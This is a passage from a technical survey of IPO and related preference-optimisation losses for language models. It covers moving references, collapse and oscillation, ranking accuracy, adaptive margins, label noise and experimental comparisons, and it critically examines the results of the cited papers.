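The mixture is therefore the Nash equilibrium of the same game with the regularisation strength raised to τ/(1 − m), which is a third higher than τ at m = 0.25. The trained policy lies farther from the reference than the mixture does. Sampling from the exact mixture over whole responses is infeasible, so the algorithm mixes the two models' log-probabilities one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution.

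Calandriello and colleagues compared online methods on summarisation. A 3-billion-parameter preference model learned from 92,820 human comparisons of summaries, and each method then trained a 770-million-parameter policy on news articles. Google's PaLM 2 model judged the results on 2,000 articles, with three random seeds per method. The table shows how often online IPO and IPO-MD beat each alternative:

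| Opponent | Online IPO | IPO-MD |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Online SLiC | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 62.1% | 60.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 79.1% | 77.8% |

Nash-MD-PG targets the same equilibrium as IPO-MD but uses ordinary policy gradients, which directly change the probability of only one of the two responses. Online IPO beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so mixing in the reference policy gave no measurable benefit at the two settings tested, m = 0.125 and 0.25.

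The lead over DPO is substantial for this task, but the lead over reinforcement learning is less informative. The reinforcement learning baseline was a single checkpoint, chosen from runs with six values of τ after 10,000 steps. For the other methods, Calandriello and colleagues chose the checkpoint, from up to 30,000 steps, that did best against this baseline. They also conclude that the two IPO methods are closer to a Nash equilibrium than the others. Beating these particular opponents does not establish that, because an equilibrium policy must win at least half of its comparisons against every possible opponent.

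A more recent method, AdvGame, extends online preference training to a game between two different language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* describes an attacker that writes prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers and a defender that learns to answer safely and helpfully. Both learn from comparisons of their latest outputs, and IPO is one of the losses that can be used to train them. The prompts change along with the responses, so the training data keep shifting towards the defender's current weaknesses.

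### Regularising towards a moving reference

Online IPO keeps the original reference throughout. Many developers instead train in rounds, collecting comparisons of the latest policy's responses and sometimes making that policy the new reference. Chen and colleagues model this with two numbers between 0 and 1, λ and α. λ is the share of compared responses that come from the latest policy, and the rest come from a fixed distribution. α sets how closely the reference follows the policy, from keeping the original reference (α = 0) to replacing it completely with the latest policy (α = 1).

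If each round solves the IPO problem exactly, the policy changes according to

log π_{t+1}(y) = α · log π_t(y) + (1 − α) · log πref(y) + p(y ≻ μ_t)/τ + constant

where μ_t is the sampling distribution in round t. Suppose that α is below 1 and the process settles down. Setting π_{t+1} equal to π_t and solving gives

π(y) ∝ πref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ μ)/(τ(1 − α)))

This is the IPO solution for the original reference with regularisation strength τ(1 − α), so a moving reference weakens the regularisation, by a factor of ten at α = 0.9. Mixing the reference into the sampled responses, as IPO-MD does, has the opposite effect on the equilibrium.

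The two-response case shows how the effect builds up. If 80% of people prefer A to B, their win rates differ by 0.3 for any μ. With a uniform original reference and τ = 1, the policy produces A this often:

| α | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 65% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 88% | 95% |
| 1 | 57% | 95% | 100% |

At α = 1, every round adds 0.3/τ to the gap, and nothing pulls the policy back towards the original model. With τ raised from 1 to 10, the policy takes ten times as many rounds to reach the same point, but it still ends up producing only A. So τ only changes how fast the policy reaches that result, a weakness of DPO that IPO was meant to remove. IPO's limit of e^(1/τ) on the change in any response's probability still applies within each round but no longer to the total change, so how far the policy ends up from the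 original model depends on when the developer stops.

### Collapse and oscillation

Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for strongly transitive preferences in which each response does strictly better than the next against at least one opponent. At α = 1, the probability of the top response tends to 1, and the policy's entropy falls every round from some round onward, tending to zero. When α is below 1, every response keeps some probability, but the policy can come arbitrarily close to collapse as τ(1 − α) shrinks. A more varied starting reference does not prevent this, because its influence fades over the rounds.

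Refreshing the reference is enough to concentrate the policy, even if the developer never collects a new comparison. In the two-response case, the gap grows at the same rate for every λ, including λ = 0, where all comparisons come from a fixed distribution. The paper's bound on the concentration for α below 1 contains λ as a factor, which would suggest that using a fixed distribution avoids the problem, but that factor does not follow from the paper's own update rule.

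Cyclic preferences cause a different problem. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + a, and that the original reference and the fixed part of the sampling distribution are uniform. A single round of IPO with uniform sampling leaves the policy at the reference. But if the policy starts slightly off balance and supplies some of its own opponents, an excess of A makes C more successful in the next round, and an excess of C then favours B. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy circles the uniform distribution without settling on it if

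α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1

With 80% majorities (a = 0.3), a fixed reference and all samples drawn from the latest policy, the policy oscillates when τ is below about 0.17. The threshold rises to about 0.40 at α = 0.9, and at α = 1 the policy oscillates for every τ. The corresponding condition for DPO has 4/τ in place of 1/τ, so DPO can oscillate at values of τ four times as large.

Training with a fixed reference oscillates because each round solves its problem completely and overshoots the balance point. If training instead takes sufficiently small gradient steps, with fresh samples at each step, the pull of the fixed reference damps the rotation close to the uniform policy for any positive τ.

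For arbitrary preferences, Chen and colleagues prove that the rounds converge to a single policy from any starting point if

α + λ‖A‖/(2τ) < 1

Here A is the matrix of preference probabilities with ½ subtracted from each entry, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This factor can grow in proportion to the number of responses, so the guarantee is of little use for a language model.

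A condition that does not depend on the number of responses follows from measuring distance by log-odds. Suppose that two policies' log-odds differ by at most D on any pair of responses. Their probabilities then differ by at most D/2 in total, which can change the difference between two win rates by at most λD/2. One round therefore shrinks the distance between the policies whenever

α + λ/(2τ) < 1

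With a fixed reference and samples only from the latest policy, any τ above 0.5 is enough. At α = 0.9, τ must be above 5.

### Simulations on HelpSteer

Chen and colleagues simulated the rounds on preferences derived from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with four responses each. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability with the sigmoid function. This produced 4,924 strongly transitive matrices and 118 cyclic ones, and they discarded the rest. They applied the update rule to each matrix for 3,000 rounds, starting from a uniform policy and without using a language model.

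On the strongly transitive matrices, the average entropy of the final policy fell almost to zero as α or 1/τ increased. On the cyclic matrices, the average size of the fluctuations rose as either increased. Chen and colleagues also tested one matrix of each type using probabilities estimated from five simulated comparisons per pair instead of the exact ones, and again saw convergence, collapse and oscillation.

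The collapse result is more relevant than the cycles, because cycles arose in only 1.6% of the prompts. The cycles are also largely a product of the method, which can compare one pair on correctness and the next on verbosity. They show that conflicting criteria can produce cycles, but are not evidence that the people who scored HelpSteer had cyclic preferences.

One of the published examples of oscillation, with α = 0.9 and λ/τ = 0.4, also conflicts with the update rule. For the cyclic matrix that Chen and colleagues print, the log-odds argument shows that the distance between any two policies shrinks by at least 3% per round, so any oscillation should die away. Their other example, with α = 0.45 and λ/τ = 8, has far weaker regularisation and is well outside the range this guarantee covers.

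The main simulations also kept λ at 0.5 and varied only α and τ, so they test the effects of a moving reference and weaker regularisation, but not the effect of changing the share of fresh responses.

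## When regularisation is too strong to learn from the feedback

IPO's target determines how far training moves the odds between two responses, but not where those odds end up. If the policy reaches the target on a pair, rearranging the definition of the log-ratio gap gives

log[π(yw | x)/π(yl | x)] = log[πref(yw | x)/πref(yl | x)] + 1/(2τ)

Training adds a fixed amount, 1/(2τ), to the reference's log-odds in favour of the preferred response, whether or not the reference ranks the pair correctly. Suppose the rejected response's log-probability under the reference is 8 higher than the preferred response's, which makes it about 3,000 times as likely. With τ = 0.1, training narrows the gap by 5, to 3. The policy then fits the pair perfectly but is still about 20 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the preferred one. The preferred response becomes the more likely of the two only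 if τ is below 0.0625.

A difference of 8 is modest for whole responses, because their log-probabilities are sums over tokens. If each token contributes about −1, a preferred response that is eight tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a log-probability about 8 lower.

Reversal is even harder when people disagree. If 80% prefer yw, IPO's optimal gap is 0.3/τ, which exceeds 8 only when τ is below 0.0375. DPO's optimal gap is 1.39/τ, which exceeds 8 at any τ below 0.17. IPO's optimal policy never shifts the log-odds of two responses by more than 1/τ, so no preferences can reverse a difference of 8 when τ is 0.125 or above.

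### Ranking accuracy

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove the general rule in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Let c be the reference's log-odds for the preferred response over the rejected one. If c is below −1/(2τ), an IPO loss of zero means the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Otherwise, any loss up to (c + 1/(2τ))² guarantees the right order. With c = −8 and τ = 0.05, the loss on the pair starts at 100 and must fall to 4 before the guarantee applies. At a loss of 10, the policy still ranks the pair wrongly if its log-odds are below their target of 2.

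*Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. The more common *reward accuracy* is the share on which the gap h is positive. A policy that meets IPO's target on every pair has a reward accuracy of 100%, but its ranking accuracy could be zero.

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for 14 open models on six preference datasets, using up to 1,000 pairs from each. Most of the preference-trained models scored below 60%. On AlpacaFarm, where several people judged each pair, DPO raised accuracy only from 41.5% to 42.1% for Zephyr-7B and from 41.9% to 42.1% for Tulu 2. These figures are below 50% probably because people tend to prefer longer answers, which have lower total probabilities. With log-probabilities averaged per token, the trained models scored 53% to 54%.

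They compared these scores with an ideal, the ranking accuracy of a policy that solves the DPO or RLHF problem exactly for the observed votes. The median ideal across several regularisation strengths was between 73% and 99%, depending on the model and on whether they averaged per token. The comparison probably overstates how badly training failed, because the ideal assumes perfect training on the test pairs, which the models' developers may never have used. The ideal also treats a unanimous vote by four people as a 99.9% preference. At τ = 0.1, such a preference adds 69 to the log-odds under DPO's formula but only 5 under IPO's, so the ideal for IPO would be lower.

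Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, using three random seeds for each model. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the gap between responses in pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

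These runs do not test the result for IPO. DPO has no finite target on a pair with one label, so with enough training a flexible model would reverse every such pair. In these runs, the best checkpoint came too early for that. IPO adds another obstacle, because some pairs stay in the wrong order however long training lasts, but this matters only if the gaps come close to their target.

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, later compared DPO with SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), which has no reference policy. SimPO scores each response by the policy's average log-probability per token and trains the preferred response to lead by a constant margin. With a Mistral 7B base model, ranking accuracy on comparisons from UltraFeedback was 70% for DPO and 78% for SimPO. With Llama 3 8B, it was 65% and 78%. The gap was smaller for models that had already had instruction training. The reference's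 ranking may have been an obstacle for DPO, but SimPO's per-token averaging could also explain these results. Neither study measured ranking accuracy under IPO.

Higher ranking accuracy is not always better. In a DPO run with Pythia 2.8B, Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's own answers rose together at first, but as the weights moved farther from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Which of two long texts the policy ranks higher matters little if it hardly ever produces either, and forcing it to reverse the ranking can change the probabilities of many other texts.

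With a single τ, a developer can correct the reference's worst rankings only by moving every pair a long way. If the reference ranks a pair incorrectly by 50 in log-odds, τ must be below 0.01 to correct it. A pair that the reference already ranks correctly by 50 then ends up with log-odds above 100. Chen and colleagues suggest setting a margin for each pair that depends on the reference's own log-odds.

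### The same target for every pair

Even where the reference has no strong bias, IPO uses the same target for every pair, regardless of how strong the preference is. *Margin Adaptive DPO* argues, as described earlier, that IPO therefore damps clear preferences and exaggerates near-ties. If 99% of people prefer one response on one pair and 55% on another, the recorded labels will usually be the same, and so will the targets.

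*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) restates a result from IPO's derivation. If pairs are drawn independently from the sampling distribution, using the same target for every pair leads to the same policy as using graded targets based on win rates. With many labels, a 55% preference therefore produces a gap of 0.05/τ and a 99% preference produces a gap of 0.49/τ.

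The reply fails when a flexible model sees each pair once and nothing links the pairs. For the 55% pair, the gap is then ten times too large, at 0.5/τ, and has the wrong sign 45% of the time. A language model does link pairs, because it uses shared parameters for similar texts. If it fits the same gap to n similar pairs, that gap is an average over n labels. For a 55% preference, the standard error is about 0.5/(τ√n), so it takes about 100 similar pairs for the random error to shrink to the size of the true gap. Longer training weakens this averaging as the model learns to distinguish the pairs.

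Averaging also helps less when the labels come from a fixed judge. A judge model that always scores one response slightly higher gives the same label every time, so repeating the comparison can't show how close the two scores are, and only comparisons with other responses can.

Averaging also does not help reverse a wrong ranking in the reference policy. It can only reduce the gap on an isolated pair below 1/(2τ), which makes the ranking harder to correct.

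### Margins for individual pairs

*Margin Adaptive DPO* proposes a method called MADPO, which adjusts the training signal to each pair. A separate reward model first estimates the difference in reward, r, between the recorded winner and loser. MADPO then multiplies the DPO loss on the pair by

w(r) = σ(c · r)/σ(r)

The coefficient c is greater than 1 when the size of r is below a chosen threshold, and less than 1 when it is above. If the reward model is correct and each pair has many labels, the optimal gap on a pair below the threshold is c · r/τ, whereas under DPO it is r/τ.

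MADPO therefore makes close preferences stronger than they really are. In one experiment, the maximum of c was 4 and the threshold was 7. With c near 4, MADPO trains the policy on an 80% preference as if 99.6% of people agreed. Even a 55% preference gets a target of τh = 0.8, above IPO's 0.5.

The weights achieve this largely by discounting labels that contradict the reward model. On the 80% pair, a label that agrees with the reward model has a weight of about 1.25, and one that disagrees has a weight of about 0.02. But with one label per pair, a positive weight only scales the loss, which still has no finite minimum, so MADPO does not replace IPO's protection in that case.

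MADPO also damps clear preferences less than its paper states. When a label contradicts the reward model by more than the threshold, MADPO fixes the weight at 1 to stop it growing exponentially. Suppose r = 8 and c = 0.5. The paper's formula for the optimum gives τh = 4, but with the fixed weight the optimum is 7.98, almost the same as under DPO.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. A language model judged 1,000 test cases twice, with the order of the summaries swapped, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The table shows MADPO's net win rate, its wins minus its losses, over a range of sampling temperatures:

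| Opponent | Net win rate of MADPO |
|---|---|
| IPO | 64.8 to 68.0 points |
| DPO | 30.9 to 35.0 points |
| β-DPO | 2.2 to 11.3 points |

β-DPO sets the regularisation strength for each batch of pairs from the batch's average gap. *Margin Adaptive DPO* attributes IPO's poor result to its rigid, uniform regularisation. The experiment shows that IPO did badly on this task, with τ chosen from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, but it does not isolate the cause. β-DPO also lacks margins for individual pairs, yet it came close to MADPO. A direct test would keep IPO's squared loss and change only the targets.

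The paper's ablation suggests that most of the benefit came from the stronger signal on close pairs. The model's net win rate against the untrained model was 80 to 83 points with only that signal, 48 to 52 with only the damping, and 42 to 45 with ordinary DPO. The full method beat the version without damping by 5.2 points when the model always chose the most likely token, but the two performed about equally at higher temperatures.

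AMaPO (Adaptive Margin-attached Preference Optimization) uses the policy's current ranking instead of a reward model. Deng and colleagues argue that existing losses push too hard on pairs the policy already ranks correctly and not hard enough on the others. IPO's push depends only on the gap h, which is zero on every pair at the start of training. IPO therefore starts by pushing equally hard on a pair the reference misranks by 8 and a pair the reference ranks correctly by 8.

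AMaPO builds on SimPO. Let s be the policy's scaled difference in per-token log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses. The method compares s with its mean and standard deviation in the current batch and computes

m = max(0, mean · (mean − s)/standard deviation)

The loss is −log σ(s − M), where the margin M is β · exp(m) if m is positive and zero otherwise. AMaPO's scaling constant, β, worked best at about 3 on one of the models. With β = 3 and a batch mean of 1, a pair just below the mean gets a margin of about 3 and a push of 0.88, while a pair just above it gets no margin and a push of 0.27. The formula relies on a positive mean, because a negative mean gives the margin to pairs that are better than average and none to the worst-ranked pairs.

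Deng and colleagues tuned every method separately and tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a baseline. The table gives win rates after a correction for answer length:

| Method | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.2% | 26.0% | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 35.6% | 11.8% | 20.3% |
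| DPO | 18.2% | 40.3% | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 22.0% | 44.7% | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| AMaPO | 26.4% | 46.1% | 24.3% | 34.5% |

SimPO also has a uniform margin, yet it beat IPO by 8 to 12 points. AMaPO's adaptive margin added only another 1 to 4 points. Having a uniform margin therefore explains little of IPO's deficit in this comparison. SimPO applies its margin to the policy's own odds and averages over tokens, and these differences seem to matter more.

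The benefit of adapting the margin also varied between models. On the Llama 3 base model, removing the adaptive scaling cut the win rate from 26.3% to 20.7%. On the Instruct version, the same change raised it from 46.1% to 47.2%, although the score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, fell from 7.2 to 7.0.

### Prompts where the reference is already good

Margins for individual pairs account for some preferences being stronger than others. The reference policy's quality also varies from prompt to prompt, and Hu and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single regularisation strength cannot suit both the prompts it handles well and those it handles badly. They proposed two main criteria for a preference loss. *Preservation* requires that training improve the policy where the reference is poor without changing it where the reference is already optimal. *Interpolation* requires that the solution move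 smoothly between the reference and the optimal policy as the regularisation strength changes.

As before, the optimal policy in their sense is the one that produces responses in proportion to their Bradley-Terry strengths.

When the policy equals the reference, the gap h is zero on every pair, so the loss is the same however good the reference is. Unless people are evenly split, the average IPO or DPO loss falls as h moves away from zero, so training changes the policy even where it was already optimal. Hu and colleagues (2024) proved the general preservation result described earlier for a broad class of losses that includes DPO, IPO and the GPO family.

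Two prompts with two possible responses each illustrate the problem. On both prompts, 80% of people prefer A. The reference produces A 80% of the time on the good prompt and 20% of the time on the bad one. IPO's optimal gap is 0.3/τ on both:

| τ | A on the good prompt | A on the bad prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.5% | 20.5% |
| 1 | 84% | 25% |
| 0.108 | 98.5% | 80% |

The value of τ that fully corrects the bad prompt almost eliminates B on the good one. Higher values protect the good prompt but leave the bad one nearly unchanged. (By IPO's own standard, the win rate, 98.5% is still an improvement on 80%.)

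IPO fails the interpolation criterion for a related reason. As τ falls towards zero, its solution approaches a policy that produces only the best response instead of matching the proportions. Hu and colleagues call this *weak interpolation* and prove that no loss in the class they study achieves the strong form.

Their 2024 paper also notes that the derivations of DPO and IPO assume the policy can take any form, while real training has constraints such as early stopping and weight decay. In a simulation, DPO and RLHF with the correct reward had the same solution without weight decay, but their solutions differed more as the researchers increased it. The researchers suggest that IPO's link to its original objective may weaken in the same way.

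### EXPO

In 2025, Hu and colleagues proposed EXPO (explicit preference optimization), which comes in two forms. Both turn the policy's probabilities into a preference probability:

P(yw ≻ yl) = π(yw)/(π(yw) + π(yl))

The *compositional* form minimises

E[log(1 + π(yl)/π(yw))] + λ · KL(πref ‖ π)

Taken alone, its first term is lowest when the policy reproduces the population's preferences. The second term is the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. The developer can estimate it from the reference policy's responses without labels.

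The *regression* form is closer to IPO. It uses a squared error in P instead of in the log-odds:

(P(yw ≻ yl) − [λ · Pref(yw ≻ yl) + 1 − λ])²

where Pref is the same quantity for the reference and λ lies between 0 and 1. Averaged over labels in both directions, the target is a weighted mean of the reference's preference and people's preference. On the good prompt both are 80%, so the policy stays at 80% for every λ. On the bad prompt, it produces A 20% of the time at λ = 1, 50% at λ = 0.5 and 80% at λ = 0. In this two-response case, the compositional form also gives a weighted mean, with weights 1/(1 + λ) on people's preference and λ/(1 + λ) on the reference.

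The regression form still preserves the 80% for A only on average over labels. On the good prompt with λ = 0.5, a single label for A raises A from 80% to 90%, while a single label for B lowers it to 40%. If 80% of labels favour A, the average result is again 80%. Both forms keep a finite optimum after a single label, provided λ is above zero.

The regression form also changes the condition for reversing a wrong ranking. When λ is below 0.5, its target for the recorded winner is above one half, however strongly the reference favours the loser. Training can take a long time to reach that target, because the slope of P is close to zero when P is near 0 or 1. At λ = 0.5, the initial push on a pair that the reference misranks by 8 is about 370 times weaker than on a pair whose responses are equally likely under the reference. By contrast, the push from the compositional form's preference term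 approaches its maximum on badly misranked pairs.

Hu and colleagues ran simulations with one prompt where the starting policy was good and one where it was bad. Over a wide range of λ, EXPO improved the policy on the bad prompt and left it unchanged on the good one. DPO and IPO improved it on the bad prompt only at regularisation strengths that made it worse on the good one. When Hu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on IMDb film reviews, both forms of EXPO had higher win rates than DPO and IPO. Win rates measure overall quality, so these results do not show whether EXPO preserved good behaviour on real prompts.

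### Wrong labels

A common claim is that IPO is robust to wrong labels. The case for it is strongest when errors are random and comparisons are unlimited. If labellers flip each label with probability ε, a preference shared by a fraction p of people appears in the data as

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

The distance of this value from one half is (1 − 2ε) times the original distance. Random flips scale every difference in win rate by this factor, so they shrink all of IPO's gaps by the same factor and leave the order of the responses unchanged. The earlier formula for unanimous preferences, (1 − 2ε)/(2τ), is a special case. This has the same effect as raising the regularisation strength from τ to τ/(1 − 2ε). A flip rate of 20%, for example, is equivalent to raising τ by two thirds. A developer who knew the flip rate could cancel its effect by lowering τ.

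With 10% of labels flipped, the optimal DPO gap falls by 20% for a 60% preference and by 54% for a 99% preference, while the optimal IPO gap falls by 20% for both.

Randomly flipped labels still make it harder to correct the reference. In the opening example, reversing a difference of 8 required a τ below 0.0625. With 20% of labels flipped, τ has to be below 0.0375 to reverse that difference on average.

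Errors in real feedback are often systematic, and IPO cannot average those out. If labellers repeatedly choose a longer but worse answer, that answer has the higher measured win rate, and IPO raises its probability just as it would if the preference were correct.

A preference label has only two possible values, so IPO's squared loss pulls the gap towards only two targets. If h is the gap in favour of the truly better response, correct labels pull it towards 1/(2τ) and wrong ones towards −1/(2τ). As long as h stays between these values, the gradient from a wrong label is at most 2/τ, twice its size at the start of training. Outside this range, the gradient with respect to the gap has no upper limit, unlike that of DPO's logistic loss. The lack of a limit is also why one wildly wrong measurement can dominate a squared loss in curve fitting.

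Larger gradients arise if updates on other pairs push h far beyond the target. At three times the target, the gradient from a wrong label is four times as large as at the start, but the gradients from correct labels also move h back towards the target. The main risk from the unbounded gradient is therefore unstable training, especially when τ is small, rather than a few wrong labels dominating the solution.

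*Margin Adaptive DPO* stress-tests only DPO and MADPO with wrong labels. The test inverted the labels on 30% of the training pairs, all with a large estimated reward difference, and removed the usual limit on gradient size. MADPO's gradients stayed close to DPO's when it used a fixed weight for strongly contradictory labels, but rose by orders of magnitude without it. The test measured gradients rather than summary quality, and inverting only the clearest preferences creates a pattern that a model could learn, unlike random error. It therefore provides no evidence for or against IPO's robustness.

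With one label per pair, a model that trains long enough can fit the wrong labels as well as the right ones. At τ = 0.1, fitting a wrong label makes the worse response about 148 times as likely, relative to the better one, as it was before training. The policy then ranks the pair wrongly only if the reference favoured the better response by less than that factor, which is a log-probability gap of 5. A large τ makes the factor small, so it stops wrong labels from reversing the reference's correct rankings in the same way that it stops right labels from correcting the reference's mistakes.

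This protection is more useful when the reference model ranks responses well. Chen and colleagues tested reference models on HH-RLHF and found that ranking responses by total probability agreed with only 46% to 47% of the labels. If the reference's ranking is unrelated to quality and 10% of labels are wrong, about nine in ten labels that contradict the reference are correct. A τ so large that training can't reverse the reference's ranking would then prevent about nine corrections for every error it prevents.

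## What experiments on language models found

The first large tests of IPO on language models appeared in 2024 and checked for over-optimisation under DPO, IPO and related losses. Later work compared the best models obtained by tuning each loss separately.

### Over-optimisation on Reddit summaries

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, IPO and the hinge-loss method SLiC on summarising Reddit posts. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using each loss at seven values of τ. Each run made one pass over about 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the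 broad patterns are more reliable than any single result.

Under all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Most of the loosely regularised runs did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse as their divergence kept growing. A quarter of the data is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150 of them. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require repeated passes over the same pairs.

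IPO ended training with a lower KL divergence than the other two losses at the same τ, and it seemed less prone to over-optimisation. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, its win rate declined little or not at all. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further from its reference and began to deteriorate almost immediately under all three losses.

The formula that *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about equally well, so the data show that there is a peak but do not determine the exact shape of the curve.

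Neither training loss nor reward accuracy predicted the quality of the summaries well. For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate. For IPO, the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models scored better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

Strong regularisation also had a drawback. Rafailov and colleagues found that response length alone explained more of the variation in DPO's log-ratios, log[π(y)/πref(y)], when the model was small or had stayed close to the reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference, relies more on simple features of the data. If so, raising τ could produce a policy that has learned the labellers' preference for long answers but few of their subtler preferences.

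### Probability outside the data

The same paper tests a prediction from IPO's mathematics, that a policy can minimise the loss while moving probability to responses that appear in no comparison. A language model has too many possible outputs to check them all, so the researchers built a miniature one, a small recurrent network that made three choices in a row with three options each time, giving only 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned it on three sequences and then trained it on a single preference between two of them.

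DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data. Under IPO, the probability of the sequences in the preference pair could fall sharply during training, and the freed probability became concentrated on a few sequences absent from the training data. The trend was similar at τ = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Results varied a good deal across repeated DPO runs, as one would expect if many different policies minimise the loss.

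The experiment shows that starting from a fine-tuned reference does not always stop IPO from shifting probability to unseen responses. However, training on one preference pair is an extreme case, and a large pretrained network may generalise better than a tiny one.

### Similar curves for every loss

Tang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the choice of loss. Their experiment also used summarisation, but they relabelled the whole dataset with an 11-billion-parameter preference model trained on human comparisons. They later used the same model to evaluate the trained policies, so it determined both the training signal and the measure of quality.

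The policies were much smaller T5X models. (The paper gives the size of its "Large" model as 110 million parameters in one place and 700 million in another.) The team trained each policy for 20,000 steps at one of two learning rates and evaluated it every 2,000 steps. Each evaluation compared the policy's summaries for 256 prompts from the training set with those of a fixed policy, which had been trained by online IPO directly from the preference model.

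Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The labels and the judge had the same source in this experiment, so the decline cannot be due to a mismatch between the labellers' preferences and the judge's. The remaining explanation is that the policies generalised badly from a finite set of pairs.

The curves for six losses, including those of DPO, IPO and SLiC, looked much alike. The losses reached similar peaks at similar KL divergences, but at different values of τ. The squared loss and a truncated version of it did best near τ = 1, while most of the others did best near τ = 10. At large values of τ, these two losses also kept the policy closer to the reference, as expected from their steeper tails. At small values, the losses hardly differed.

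The best values of τ are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, Tang and colleagues report that DPO performed best overall near τ = 1, which suggests that a range of values works about equally well. At τ = 0.01, DPO quickly moved too far from the starting model and lost quality, while at τ = 100 it stayed too close to that model to reach its best performance.

In a second experiment, they trained on the original human labels and used Google's PaLM 2 to judge summaries of 2,000 articles. Every loss did best with τ between about 0.1 and 1, so the earlier difference in best τ between IPO and DPO did not recur. Peak performance was again similar across the losses. In direct comparisons between the models trained at τ = 0.1, none had a clear advantage.

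### Better, or only closer to the reference?

The two studies are compatible. Rafailov and colleagues compared the losses at equal τ, where IPO regularises more strongly. Tang and colleagues also compared them at equal KL divergence, and most of the difference disappeared.

Suppose that quality depends only on distance from the reference policy, and follows the same curve for every loss. At a given small τ, DPO might then land past the peak and IPO just before it. IPO would look resistant to over-optimisation, even though a larger τ would have given DPO the same result. The IPO runs with the 6.9-billion-parameter model fit this account, because a policy that never goes far beyond the peak cannot lose much quality.

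They do not prove it, though, because Tang and colleagues tested only small models, and large ones may be able to move further from the reference model under IPO before quality falls. Settling the question would require lowering IPO's τ until its divergence matched that of the declining DPO runs, then comparing win rates. The available evidence suggests that IPO's advantage at equal τ comes mainly from stronger regularisation.

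This conclusion applies only to training on a fixed dataset, since online IPO clearly beat online DPO in the experiments by Calandriello and colleagues.

### Comparisons at one setting

Many early comparisons used the same τ for every method. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, trained Mistral 7B with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO, all at τ = 0.1. KTO learns from individual responses marked as good or bad, while CPO drops the reference policy from DPO's loss and adds a supervised term. Each model made one pass over about 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

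The study had three starting points: the pretrained model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning on conversations, and a version that Mistral had already trained to follow instructions. IPO's standing among the four methods depended on the starting point, as the scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, illustrate:

| Starting model | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
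| Pretrained | 36.0% | 19.9% | 42.2% | 34.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 30.6% | 31.3% | 34.7% | 27.9% |
| Instruction-tuned | 33.6% | 38.1% | 38.3% | 38.5% |

The supervised model scored 26.8% before any preference training. IPO ranked last when training began from the first starting point, second from the second and third from the third. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, IPO scored slightly higher than DPO when training began from the pretrained model (52.3% against 51.2%), but lower after supervised fine-tuning (41.4% against 44.8%).

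On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers in conversations from 0 to 10. When training started from the pretrained model, IPO and DPO both scored below the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, while KTO and CPO roughly matched it. When training started from the instruction-tuned model, IPO had the highest average, at 7.60, followed by DPO and KTO at 7.51 and CPO at 7.08. The paper's text calls KTO the best method in this second setting, but its table has IPO ahead. IPO's lead is small, since further supervised training of the same model gave 7.47.

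Saeidi and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data. After supervised fine-tuning, all four methods did best on MT-Bench when trained on 1,000 to 10,000 pairs, a small part of the dataset. This agrees with the early peaks on Reddit summaries.

The design cannot show whether a method did better because it is the better method or because the value of τ suited it. The same τ regularises IPO more strongly than DPO, and either method might have done better at another value.

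### A tuned comparison

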